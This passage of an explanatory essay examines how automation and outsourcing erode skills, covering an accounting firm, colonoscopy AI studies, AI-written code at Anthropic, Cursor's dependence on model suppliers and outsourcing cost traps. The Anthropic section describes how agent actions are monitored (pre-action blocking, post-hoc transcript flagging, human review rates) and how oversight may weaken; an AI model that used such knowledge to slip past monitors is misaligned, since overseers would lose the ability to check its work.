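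Part of that work was accounting for fixed assets such as buildings, machinery and cars. A company spreads the cost of an asset over several years, which accountants call depreciation. In Finland the amount for a given year can differ between the company's accounts and its tax return. If a company writes off €10,000 of a machine's cost in its accounts but €15,000 for tax, for example, someone has to record and track the €5,000 difference. Otherwise, the differences build up over the years and become hard to trace. The law gives little practical guidance, so accountants learn the work mainly by doing it.

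In 2008 AccComp bought a program, which the researchers call FAMSyst, to take over most of this. The accountants entered each asset's cost and how to depreciate it. The program calculated the depreciation for both purposes and filled in a report that looked just like the tax office's own form. It also produced answers to questions the tax office was likely to ask. The program's maker updated it whenever the law changed.

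AccComp's managers had some idea of the risk. They made one accountant the "key user", who went to outside training and passed the lessons on to the others. The program also had a help function that showed how it reached a figure.

But the program worked so well that the accountants saw little reason to use either. They rarely opened the help function. One recalled tuning out during training because the program would take care of any change in the law. Another copied the program's prepared answers into her replies to the tax office without much thought. They also stopped checking the reports, although they were still legally responsible for them. In Fine and Whitney's terms, they had stopped verifying that what they received met the specification.

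Rinta-Kahila and colleagues think the help function may even have encouraged this. The accountants felt safe relying on the program because they knew they could look up an explanation if they needed one.

### What the removal exposed

In 2015 AccComp's management replaced FAMSyst and the firm's main accounting system with a single standard system because they wanted everyone to use the same software. They did not realise how much of the fixed-asset work FAMSyst had been doing. The new system had no special functions for that work, so the accountants had to go back to calculating depreciation in Excel.

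The accountants could ask for features in the new system, but not for functions they did not know about, according to Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018) in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*. One omitted function, which someone had taken for a "luxury feature", recorded the differences between depreciation in the accounts and depreciation for tax.

Months later, the tax office and AccComp's clients began asking why balance sheets did not add up. Nobody had recorded the differences, because FAMSyst had always recorded them. One accountant said they "kind of didn't even know" they had to do this. A client asked how it could trust AccComp's figures. AccComp had to call in consultants from FAMSyst's maker, who traced the differences and produced correct tax reports.

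The key user, who was unhappy about the decision, had left soon after it. This made the shortage of knowledge worse, but the other accountants had already lost most of theirs while working at the firm. FAMSyst's maker now had the knowledge the firm lacked, though it had not become a competitor, as Asus did to Dell. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues point out that this position gives a software company more bargaining power over its customer.

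Before the program was removed, it had nearly eliminated the errors and unclear entries that used to bring questions from the tax office. AccComp's results improved while its accountants' skills declined, so a manager looking for trouble would have seen no warning sign like the late projects at Boeing and Fiat.

### Learning the work again

The accountants studied the tax rules and FAMSyst's manual on their own. They could still open old client records in the program, so they worked backwards from its figures to find out how it had calculated them. They solved difficult cases together, asked colleagues in other departments and wrote manuals. The company held workshops and sent them to courses run by the chamber of commerce, and this time attendance was compulsory.

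By mid-2017, about two years after the decision to remove the program, their skills were clearly improving. One accountant, who had done fixed assets only on the side, now spent most of her time on them and disliked the change. Frimpong uses the 2018 paper to argue against assuming that skills return by themselves once an organisation withdraws a system. At AccComp, the skills returned because people spent a lot of time relearning them, with old records to copy from and outside experts to call on.

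AccComp tried to automate the repetitive parts again, but it also wanted the knowledge to come from the whole team, with the team leader helping only when nobody else could.

### How complacency spread

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the loss with a pattern from management theory called "shifting the burden". In this pattern, a problem has both a quick remedy and a slow, lasting one. The quick remedy works, so people neglect the slow one and eventually cannot do without the quick one. At AccComp, the problem was that fixed-asset accounting was tedious and difficult. The accountants could make it easier by becoming good at it or by leaving it to the program.

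As long as the program's reports were right, they saw no reason to pay attention, and the less attention they paid, the less they knew. This made the work harder to do without the program, so they needed it more. The Andersons described much the same cycle in manufacturing.

Managers reinforced this. The program saved the accountants time, which improved the firm's performance, and nothing seemed to be going wrong, so managers had no obvious business reason to insist on training. They required it only of the key user and never tested what the others knew. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues count this as organisational complacency, which in turn made individual accountants more complacent. The accountants could take the lack of testing as a sign that they didn't need the knowledge. Because the reports were correct, managers could assume that the accountants had it.

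The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Only four interviewees had experienced the loss themselves, and they were describing it in retrospect. Nobody had measured their skills before the program arrived. Two of the four had joined the department at about that time, so their lack of skill came partly from never learning the harder cases rather than forgetting them. It is also unclear how long AccComp used the program, since the 2023 paper says seven years and the 2018 paper says more than a decade.

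One could also object that the program never failed and that AccComp's mistake was to remove it. *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI* (Rinta-Kahila, 2024) reports that the firm's accounting manager still thought the program highly beneficial and believed that complacency had caught his team off guard. Losing a skill does no harm if nobody will need it again, but AccComp did need it again, because of a decision about software standards that had nothing to do with depreciation. Its accountants had also been signing reports they could not check.

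### Colonoscopies in Poland

The accounting firm's software, FAMSyst, was built around Finnish tax law. The best-known evidence about AI and skill loss comes from medicine, where researchers could count results instead of relying on people's memories. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for and removes adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI systems can now mark suspicious spots on the video. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. In a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials, AI raised this rate by 8.1 percentage points.

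In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres, comparing roughly the three months before the centres introduced AI with the three months after. The centres began using AI in late 2021 as part of a larger trial. From then on, the date determined whether the system was on, so doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. The researchers left out each centre's first 100 examinations after the introduction, to give the doctors time to get used to the AI.

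The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience. Before their clinics introduced AI, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4 percent. Afterwards, when working without AI, they found at least one in 145 of 648, or 22.4 percent. The difference was 6.0 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5 points. After the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 percent lower than before.

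If AI caused the whole fall in unassisted detection, a centre that used AI on half its days would lose most of the gain from those days to worse detection on the others. The centres could see the fall only because the AI was repeatedly switched off during the trial. A hospital that used AI for every patient would have no unassisted examinations to compare, and its detection rate might look better than ever.

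The doctors found about 0.06 advanced adenomas per examination in both periods. The study therefore doesn't show that they missed more of these growths, which are the most dangerous kind. But advanced adenomas are rare, and the confidence interval includes a rise or fall of about half.

### Other possible explanations

The researchers did not randomize which examinations came before AI and which came after, so anything else that changed that winter could have affected the result. The later patients were younger (median age 59, down from 62), which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, who have more adenomas, which would raise it. The reasons for the examinations also differed, and for more than a third of the patients the reason was unknown. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds the season and longer-term trends as possible explanations.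 It found no other study with direct evidence of such a loss of skill among clinicians.

Workload is a more serious concern. The figures include 795 examinations from before AI was introduced and 1,382 from after (648 without AI and 734 with it), even though the later total excludes the first 100 examinations at each centre. Doctors who are suddenly much busier may look less carefully, whether or not they have used AI. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

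Doctors with decades of experience are unlikely to have forgotten how to recognise an adenoma in three months. They may instead have got used to waiting for the AI to mark something, and looked less actively when it was off. Budzyń and colleagues wrote of an effect on the doctors' behaviour. A missed adenoma is just as bad for the patient either way, but a habit of inattention might be much easier to reverse than a lost skill.

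### A Norwegian trial that found no loss

A newer study did not find the same effect. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Yuichi Mori had also worked on the Polish study. The researchers on the Norwegian study had expected the doctors to learn something from AI that would last after they stopped using it.

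| | Poland | Norway, experienced | Norway, less experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Doctors** | 19 | 6 | 7 |
| **Finding counted** | At least one adenoma | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| **Before AI** | 28.4% | 28.3% | 31.9% |
| **While using AI** | Not part of the comparison | 26.7% | 39.5% |
| **Without AI afterwards** | 22.4% | 27.2% | 36.3% |
| **Odds afterwards compared with before (95% confidence interval)** | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

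An odds ratio of 1 means no change. Both Norwegian intervals include 1, so Pedersen and colleagues found neither a lasting gain nor a lasting loss. The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI, but most of that benefit disappeared when the AI was removed. The final figure of 36.3 percent looks like an improvement mainly because the doctors with the highest rates did more of the last examinations, while three of the seven doctors did 25 or fewer.

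The two studies conflict less than they appear to. The result for the experienced Norwegian doctors is compatible with a moderate loss, and their confidence interval overlaps with the Polish one. These doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. The Norwegian doctors stopped using AI altogether and had time to readjust, while the Polish doctors kept switching between working with and without it. The Norwegian measure also leaves out polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, which a less attentive doctor might be more likely to miss.

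Some specialists lean towards the more hopeful view. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a different study by Okumura and colleagues, called its findings "a reassuring signal". For now, the Polish result gives clinics a reason to keep measuring how well their doctors do without AI, but it does not prove that AI made them worse. Neither the Polish nor the Norwegian researchers compared their doctors with a similar group who never used AI, which would have shown what else was changing at the time. Experiments on programmers' skills have made that kind of comparison.

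## Software teams that hand the writing of code to AI

Shen and Tamkin, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the AI system Claude, ran such an experiment on programmers for *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They recruited 52 people, most of them junior engineers, who regularly used the programming language Python but didn't know Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. Everyone had to write two small programs with Trio, and a randomly chosen half could ask an AI assistant that was able to write the whole answer. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

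In Shen and Tamkin's study, programmers who had an AI assistant scored an average of 50 percent on a quiz, while those who worked without it averaged 67 percent. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers with the assistant finished about two minutes faster, a difference that could be due to chance. Those who asked it to explain things did much better on the quiz than those who had it write or repair the code. But Shen and Tamkin didn't choose how each person used the assistant, so the people who asked for explanations may have been more eager to learn.

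Random assignment makes it unlikely that something else explains the gap between the two groups, whereas in Poland busier clinics might have explained it. But the experiment measured what people learned in about an hour, not what experienced people forget over years. Its participants were in much the same position as AccComp's newer accountants.

Experienced programmers may also misjudge how AI affects their work. Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, cites a 2025 trial by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Experienced developers working on large projects they knew well took 19 percent longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them faster. The tools have improved a great deal since then, so the slowdown is probably out of date. The mistaken belief is still a warning, because people who can't tell whether a tool speeds them up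 may also not notice that they are losing a skill.

### From finishing a line to leading a project

Programmers began by handing over very small pieces of their work. GitHub Copilot, which Sacra's *Why SpaceX bought Cursor* credits with pioneering AI autocompletion in 2021, suggested how to finish the code a programmer was typing. Chatbots then wrote short pieces of code, which programmers copied into their files. Agents that edit whole files themselves followed in 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Anthropic's agents now also run the code and delegate hours of work to other agents.

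Klotz (2026) explains in *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* that a coding agent takes a general description of a task, plans a solution, writes the code, tests it, looks for the cause of any failure and tries again. He cites a study of more than 129,000 public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Between 16 and 23 percent of them had adopted coding agents within months of the tools' release.

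Each step changed what programmers practise. When they accept a suggested line, they still decide how the program will work and read the line in context, but when they give an agent a whole task, they may see only the finished result.

Companies have published many figures on how far this has gone, but they count different things.

| Who and when | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Google, June 2024 | 50% | Characters from accepted AI suggestions, as a share of those plus the characters people typed |
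| Google, October 2024 | More than 25% | New code that AI generated and engineers then reviewed and accepted |
| Microsoft, April 2025 | About 30% | Code that AI generates at the company |
| US programmers on GitHub, published January 2026 | About 29% | Functions written in Python |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | More than 80% | Lines merged into the company's production code |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | 26% | AI research and development work that Claude "leads" |

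Google's two figures probably measure different things, since otherwise its engineers would have halved their use of AI within four months. Fortune (2026) reported the figures for Microsoft and GitHub, and an Anthropic spokesperson's estimate that AI wrote 70 to 90 percent of Anthropic's code. Anthropic's engineers build the tool they use, so its figures don't show what is normal elsewhere.

Anthropic's 80 percent figure has the clearest definition, the share of lines merged into production code that the company can attribute to Claude. That share was in the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic considers the figure conservative because it can't trace all of Claude's work and because some of the remaining lines come from other programs rather than people. Its leaders have also put the share at 90 percent or more, but they included scripts and experimental code. Both figures could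 be right. If a team merges 1,000 lines, 800 of them by Claude, and Claude also writes 1,000 lines of scripts that the team never merges, Claude has written 80 percent of the merged code and 90 percent of all the code.

People outside the company have questioned such claims. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted in March 2025 that AI would write 90 percent of code within three to six months, and articles later reported that this had happened at Anthropic. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputed those reports about seven months after the prediction. It predates the recent increase, so it doesn't contradict the May 2026 figure.

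Even an accurate figure for the AI's share of the code doesn't show how much code people still write. Anthropic says its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If people wrote 20 percent of that, they would be writing 1.6 times as much as in 2024. The real amount must be smaller, because some of the 20 percent is machine-generated, and one employee said they hadn't written any code themselves for about five months. But the AI's share can rise sharply without anyone getting less practice if the total grows enough.

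### What it means for Claude to "lead"

The most recent of these figures comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* and covers research as well as code. It is based on a scale that the research organisation Epoch AI developed and Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large pieces of work under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

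Claude led less than 1 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26 percent in August. By then more than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. The increase may exaggerate how much changed in those six months. If many tasks were already just short of AL4, a modest improvement could have moved them all to AL4 at once.

According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledged that using AI to judge AI's work carries risk and that there is no standard method.

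Despite the name, the index doesn't measure whether Claude chooses what to work on. An engineer who writes a general instruction has already chosen the task. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open research problem, whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents designed every experiment and did far better than two human researchers had in about a week. But people had picked the problem and decided how to score the answers. The result also didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

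Anthropic has tested smaller choices more directly, using 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed Claude only the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the researcher or the model had the better idea. It favored Anthropic's best model 51 percent of the time in November 2025, and a newer model 64 percent of the time by April 2026.

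These percentages make the models look better than they are, because Anthropic picked moments when people had chosen badly. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move had been good, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. The comparison suggests that the models are improving, but it gives a company little reason to leave such decisions to them yet.

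No outside body had verified any of these company figures when they appeared. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes the public evidence on automated AI research as almost entirely dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data so they can monitor measurements like these.

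Outside scrutiny has begun, but the public can see little of it. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported on an investigation in which METR had a high level of access to the company. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other AI developers. METR also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

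### Who still understands the code

When Claude writes the code, Anthropic's engineers direct and review it. Their reviews are part of the company's ability to oversee the work, much as Railtrack's checks on its contractors were meant to be. Anthropic says that human review became a bottleneck as the amount of code grew.

The company has responded by automating some of the reviewing too. A Claude reviewer now checks every proposed change for faults before anyone can merge it. When Anthropic tested the reviewer on past changes, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the claude.ai service. Skilled engineers had missed those bugs, so the reviewer adds something. But it would have missed the rest, and a reviewer built on the same kind of model that wrote the code may share some of that model's blind spots.

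If the automated reviewer catches most of what a person would notice, the engineers may stop reading closely, as the accountants at AccComp did. Anthropic hasn't shown whether this has happened.

People also see very little of what the agents do. According to Raj, about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time in August. An automated monitor checks each action before an agent carries it out, and it blocked about one in 47,000. A second system reviews the agents' work afterwards and flags around 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 go to people. Business Today reports that the system flags one or two transcripts in a thousand, so people read roughly one in one to two million this way. These monitors look for dangerous actions rather than badly written code. The engineers who gave the agents their tasks may read many more transcripts.

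Anthropic reports that for a year its staff have had to correct Claude, redirect it or take over from it less and less often. On the most open-ended tasks, Claude's success rate reached 76 percent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another Claude decides whether a session succeeded, and one of the conditions is that the user didn't need to make corrections. These trends don't necessarily show that oversight is going well, because corrections would also become rarer if engineers had stopped noticing mistakes.

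Claude's improvement is still probably the main reason. Anthropic also gives each new model a fixed exercise, which is to make a piece of code run as fast as possible while it still passes the same correctness checks. The result doesn't depend on how attentive people are. In May 2025 Anthropic's model made the code about 3 times faster on average, and in April 2026 a newer one made it about 52 times faster.

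It is harder to establish whether engineers can understand Claude's code. Anthropic defines good code partly as code that another engineer can understand and build on. In late 2025, many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code, and by May 2026 many thought it was about as good, though they didn't all agree. These opinions don't show whether anyone can explain or repair the code.

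Some employees' remarks, published by Anthropic, are less reassuring. One employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Another said colleagues used to ask one another for small favours, such as help getting a program to run, and that each favour made them more aware of one another. They now ask Claude, which is faster. If Cohen and Levinthal were right that a team needs shared background to use what its specialists know, losing these exchanges could harm the team even if every member stayed skilled. These few remarks don't show how common such experiences are.

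Surveys of employees wouldn't settle it either. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a risk report that Anthropic had published in February and found that the report's staff survey gave little evidence about the level of risk. METR objected to the survey's sample size, wording and coarse questions, and noted that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such questions.

### More code, but not as many more products

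Studies of output outside Anthropic suggest more modest gains from all this code. In research that MIT Sloan described in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, with no matching rise in downloads.

If both increases applied to the same team, it would do more than twice as much coding for each release as before (2.8 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 2.2). Some of the extra code might be waiting for review, which would mean the team has more code to check than it can manage. Some might be for internal tools that nobody would have built otherwise, or for products that few people want, and in those cases the team may be able to understand everything it writes.

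These output figures don't show whether programmers have kept their skills. A team that ships more could be learning faster, because it can try more ideas, or it could be relying on code that none of its members could repair. Rohde describes how managers might mistake the second kind of team for the first. They see plausible output, conclude that the ability to produce it is secure, and hire fewer people. Gradually, the team has to do more checking, knows less about how the system developed, and has fewer junior programmers learning from senior ones. Rohde offers this as a mechanism that fits several kinds of evidence, but he doesn't claim to have measured it.

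The costs could be large if he is right. Klotz cites a common estimate that 60 to 80 percent of a program's lifetime cost comes after its initial development, from running, maintaining and improving it. The estimate predates coding agents, which can do some of that work too. But it suggests that a company gains little from writing a program cheaply if nobody can work out later why it fails.

A company could test this by taking the AI away some of the time, much as the Polish clinics did by accident. Each month it might pick a few faults at random, have engineers repair them without AI, and record how long the repairs take and whether the engineers can explain the code. It could tell a loss of skill from a change in the difficulty of the faults if it began the test before handing over more work and also followed a similar team that kept writing its own code. Neither Anthropic's figures nor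 those of Demirer and colleagues come from a test like this.

### Cursor and the companies that supply it

A company that builds its product on someone else's AI has a different problem, as Cursor's history shows. Cursor is a tool for writing, editing and reviewing code with AI, made by Anysphere, a company founded in 2022. It first became popular because its users could choose among AI models from several companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models*.

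Both suppliers also began selling their own coding tools, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, so they competed with their customer, as Asus and BenQ had. They had a price advantage because they could run their own models at cost, while Cursor had to pay what they charged. Unlike Dell or Motorola, Cursor had never made the most important part of its product, so it had no skill in making it to lose.

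Cursor tried to become less dependent by developing its own models, and released one called Composer in October 2025. But training a model that can match the best ones takes enormous computing power, and in April 2026 Cursor formed a partnership with SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which had taken over his AI company xAI in February. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Ends Cursor Partnership Over SpaceX Buyout* reports that the agreement let SpaceX either buy Cursor for $60 billion or pay a $10 billion break-up fee. SpaceX chose to buy in June. It said it had been training a model with Cursor for several months, according to Fortune (2026).

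SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on August 14, giving Cursor an owner with its own models and computers. The purchase also gave OpenAI, one of Cursor's suppliers, a reason to stop supplying it. Two weeks later, in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI announced that it intended to end Cursor's access on November 12 and would provide no future models in the meantime. OpenAI's contract allowed it to cancel for a limited time after Cursor changed hands.

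OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms. Twitter, which Musk bought and SpaceX now owns, had broken an earlier contract with OpenAI, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. The admission concerned distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. OpenAI, as the supplier, was worried about what its customer might learn, whereas Dell and Motorola had reason to worry about what a supplier might learn from working for them.

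OpenAI had other possible motives. Musk had sued the company and lost earlier in the year. IDC, a market research firm, argued in *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) that the withdrawal made access to models a competitive weapon and strengthened Codex. OpenAI's stated concern about its terms and its interest in selling Codex both favored withdrawal, so it is impossible to tell from the decision which mattered more.

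The immediate threat to Cursor was smaller than the headlines suggested. Its co-founder Michael Truell said that OpenAI's models handled only about 5 percent of user traffic. He had good reason to play down the loss, but Cursor had other suppliers, and its users could still have connected to OpenAI through their own accounts at standard prices. Claude already handled a large share of the work, and Anthropic promised more computing power for it. Cursor therefore depended far more on Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, than on OpenAI, and would have found a similar notice from Anthropic much harder to absorb.

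OpenAI never carried out the threat. On November 12 it extended Cursor's access, and at the end of the month SpaceX renamed the product Grok Build, after xAI's Grok models. On December 2 OpenAI and SpaceX announced a new agreement. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that the agreement covers OpenAI's whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, the model OpenAI had been particularly concerned about in August. OpenAI said the agreement strengthened protections on how customers use its models and their output.

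Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* reports that neither company disclosed the financial terms. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* gives some unconfirmed guesses about why OpenAI changed its mind, including that it wanted more revenue before selling shares to the public and that SpaceX hoped to rent data centre space to OpenAI. It isn't clear what would stop the same dispute from starting again.

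Cursor's history is evidence of the power suppliers have over a company that can't replace them. It isn't evidence of hollowing out, because Cursor knew more about building AI models in 2026 than when it started. Its customers might be hollowed out, though, since their programmers may be giving up work they used to do themselves.

Klotz points out that a company building its own software with AI owns the code but relies on an outside supplier for the AI that wrote it. If its programmers understand the code, they depend on the supplier only for capacity, and losing access would slow them down until they found another supplier. If they no longer understand it, they would need another AI before they could safely change their own product.

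## Why each step looked profitable, and where the cases differ

Unlike Cursor, which had little choice about buying its models, Dell, Boeing and Fiat chose to give work to suppliers, partly because they expected to save money. Hart-Smith thought two common accounting practices made outsourcing look cheaper than it was. Companies judged themselves by their return on net assets, and they charged shared costs to whatever work was still in-house.

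### Return on net assets

Return on net assets is a company's profit divided by the assets it employs, such as factories and machines. Suppose a company earns $20 million a year on assets of $100 million, a return of 20 percent. It then sells half its plant for $50 million and buys parts from a supplier instead, and its profit falls to $13 million. Its return rises to 26 percent (13 ÷ 50), although it earns about a third less.

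Whether the sale was sensible depends on what the company can earn with the $50 million. At a 10 percent return it would earn $5 million, bringing total profit to $18 million, which is still less than before. If profit had fallen only to $17 million, the total would be $22 million and the company would have been right to sell. The ratio rises in both cases, so managers can't use it to tell which one they are in.

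Hart-Smith accepted the ratio as a broad goal but objected to managers who treated selling assets as always better than investing. A company with a large factory and few sales has a low return, which it can raise by selling machines or by developing new products for the same machines and people. Selling the machines leaves it less able to respond when demand recovers. A company with obsolete equipment can report an excellent return while its sales decline, because the equipment has so little book value.

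He also argued that the ratio makes sense only for a company that does all its own work, or for a company and its suppliers taken together. Someone still has to own the factory, and a brand without one is in effect paying rent on its suppliers' equipment through the price of each product.

Boeing's Jim Albaugh later said that pursuing this ratio had contributed to the company's mistakes on the 787. But Boeing might have looked for partners anyway, to share the risk of an expensive new aircraft.

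The consultancy Bain defends measures of this kind, arguing that managers who never see what capital costs have every reason to ask for as much as they can get. When the defence company Northrop Grumman began measuring the return on net assets of each of its businesses, it found that some used a lot of capital for little profit, and its executives could then cut back. Bain sells this sort of advice, but a company that ignores its assets can waste money. It could avoid both mistakes by charging each business for the capital it uses and looking at the profit left over. With a charge of 10 percent, the profit left over in the example falls from $10 million to $8 million when the company sells the plant.

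### Overhead that stays behind

Overhead is the cost of things that many products share, such as engineering, management and buildings. Accountants divide it among the products, often in proportion to the labour each one takes. Chuck Agne, the Boeing supplier manager, told SME, a manufacturing engineers' association, that a company as big as Boeing couldn't make single parts at a competitive cost because of its overhead. Small shops may well have been cheaper, but outsourcing a part saves Boeing money only if the shop's price is lower than the costs Boeing stops paying, and Boeing may still have to pay much of the overhead.

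Outsourcing also creates new overhead. Hart-Smith listed more detailed specifications, transport, and the inspectors and engineers a company has to station at its suppliers. Because the outsourced part was no longer in-house work, accountants could not charge these costs to it, so they added them to the overhead on the work that remained. He knew of parts that had to be completely remanufactured before they could be installed on the aircraft. According to the Los Angeles Times, Boeing's executives later admitted they hadn't realised that outsourcing work on the 787 would require more management from Boeing.

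A small example shows the effect of overhead that remains after a part is outsourced. Suppose a company makes five parts. Each costs $80 a year in labour and materials, and together they share $100 a year of engineering. A supplier offers to provide any of them for $90. The full cost of each part is $80 plus a fifth of the engineering, or $100, so buying the first one seems to save $10. But the company still employs the engineers, and the accountants now divide the $100 among the four remaining parts.

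| Parts made in-house before the step | Full cost of each | Reported saving from buying one | Company's total cost afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $100 | $10 | $510 |
| 4 | $105 | $15 | $520 |
| 3 | $113 | $23 | $530 |
| 2 | $130 | $40 | $540 |
| 1 | $180 | $90 | $550 |

The company started with a total cost of $500. At each of the five steps it pays $90 for a part that used to cost it $80, so its real costs rise by $50 in all, while its accounts show savings of about $178. The reported saving grows at each step because the same $100 of engineering is spread over fewer parts, and a manager could easily take that growth as proof that the outsourcing is working.

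If the company makes *n* parts before a step, the reported saving is

80 + 100 ÷ *n* − 90 = 100 ÷ *n* − 10

which is positive whenever *n* is less than 10. A company with twenty parts would correctly keep them all. If it lost more than half its business, the same calculation would tell it to start outsourcing, although neither its own direct costs nor the supplier's price had changed.

In IndustryWeek's *Make vs. Buy* (2020), by the consultant Kevin Carson, the process also starts with a fall in sales. Carson imagines a factory with $30 million of overhead and 250,000 hours of production a year, which is $120 of overhead per hour. A small downturn cuts production to 220,000 hours and raises the rate to $136. Buying parts now looks cheaper, so the factory outsources some work, and two years later it is down to 150,000 hours at $200 each. Firms tend to outsource high-volume parts first, which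 leaves the factory with small batches that need more attention and setup time.

Carson recommends calculating the rate as if the factory were always busy. This would stop the reported saving from growing but wouldn't always prevent the mistake. If five parts were the normal workload in the example, each would still appear to cost $100, and the company would still buy all five for $90 each.

A more reliable rule, from Khan's MIT lecture notes *Managerial Accounting and Control* (2007), is to separate the costs a company would avoid by dropping a product from those it would keep paying. Khan uses a teaching case about Bridgeton, a supplier to the three big American carmakers that stopped making mufflers and oil pans after the 1988 model year. Within a year, its profit on manifolds fell from 23 percent of sales to 14 percent, and its profit on doors fell from 33 percent to 25 percent, although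 labour and materials took about the same share of sales as before.

Manifolds were the next candidate for outsourcing. Khan estimated that if Bridgeton gave them up too, its profit on doors would fall to 10 percent of sales and its total profit would be almost 60 percent lower than if it kept them. Doors would then look weak as well. He called this the "death spiral". His estimate assumes that Bridgeton would lose all its manifold sales, so profit would fall less if it bought manifolds from a supplier and resold them.

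Bridgeton charged overhead in proportion to labour costs, and mufflers and oil pans needed the most labour per dollar of sales, followed by manifolds. This accounting method therefore tends to push out the most labour-intensive work, which may also be where employees get much of their practice.

A company can escape the spiral by cutting overhead when it outsources parts, as Assembly Magazine advises. The magazine goes too far in claiming that total costs must otherwise rise. In the example, the company would save $10 a part with a supplier that charged $70, even if it kept every engineer.

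Hart-Smith preferred to bring in more work. When Douglas had too little to do in the 1970s, its Santa Monica plant took outside jobs that suited its workers' skills. To keep the price competitive, the only overhead it added to the direct costs was the cost of the man who found the work and his secretary, because it would have had to pay the rest anyway. He also described a German aerospace factory that took on work from other industries because there were too few orders for space structures to keep people with all the necessary skills busy.

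### When the engineers leave too

The company in the example now buys all five parts and spends $550 a year. If it dismisses the engineers, its costs fall to $450 a year, $50 less than when it made everything itself. Its costs rise at each of the five steps and then fall below where they started. A manager who knew this in advance would buy all the parts at once. The worst plan would be to outsource everything but never cut the overhead.

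The engineers may have done more than help make the parts, however. They may also have written specifications, checked deliveries and worked out why two parts didn't fit together. Suppose the company has a 5 percent chance each year of badly needing them. The company should keep them, and go on making the parts, if

chance of needing them × cost of lacking them > $50

If the company has a 5 percent chance of needing the engineers in any year, dismissing them is a mistake only if lacking them would cost more than $1,000, or two years of the company's original spending. If it would cost $1,200, the expected loss is $60 a year. But the company would still have about a 60 percent chance of going ten years without needing them (0.95 to the tenth power), and its managers could then point to $500 of savings and no losses.

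A company can keep some of its engineers when it outsources. If $30 a year paid for enough people to specify and check the parts, the company would spend $480 and still save $20. The engine maker that hired specialists in control systems did something like this. It works only if those people can stay competent without making the parts, and Fine and Whitney left open whether they can.

### Four reasons for taking the step

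In the example, a company that outsources the first part has miscounted its costs. It could discover this by checking whether its total spending fell, and with better accounts it would change its mind. Hart-Smith believed Douglas had made this mistake, though he published no figures to prove it. Railtrack's accounts may have been accurate, but its early savings were misleading because its contractors were losing money, so the low prices could not last.

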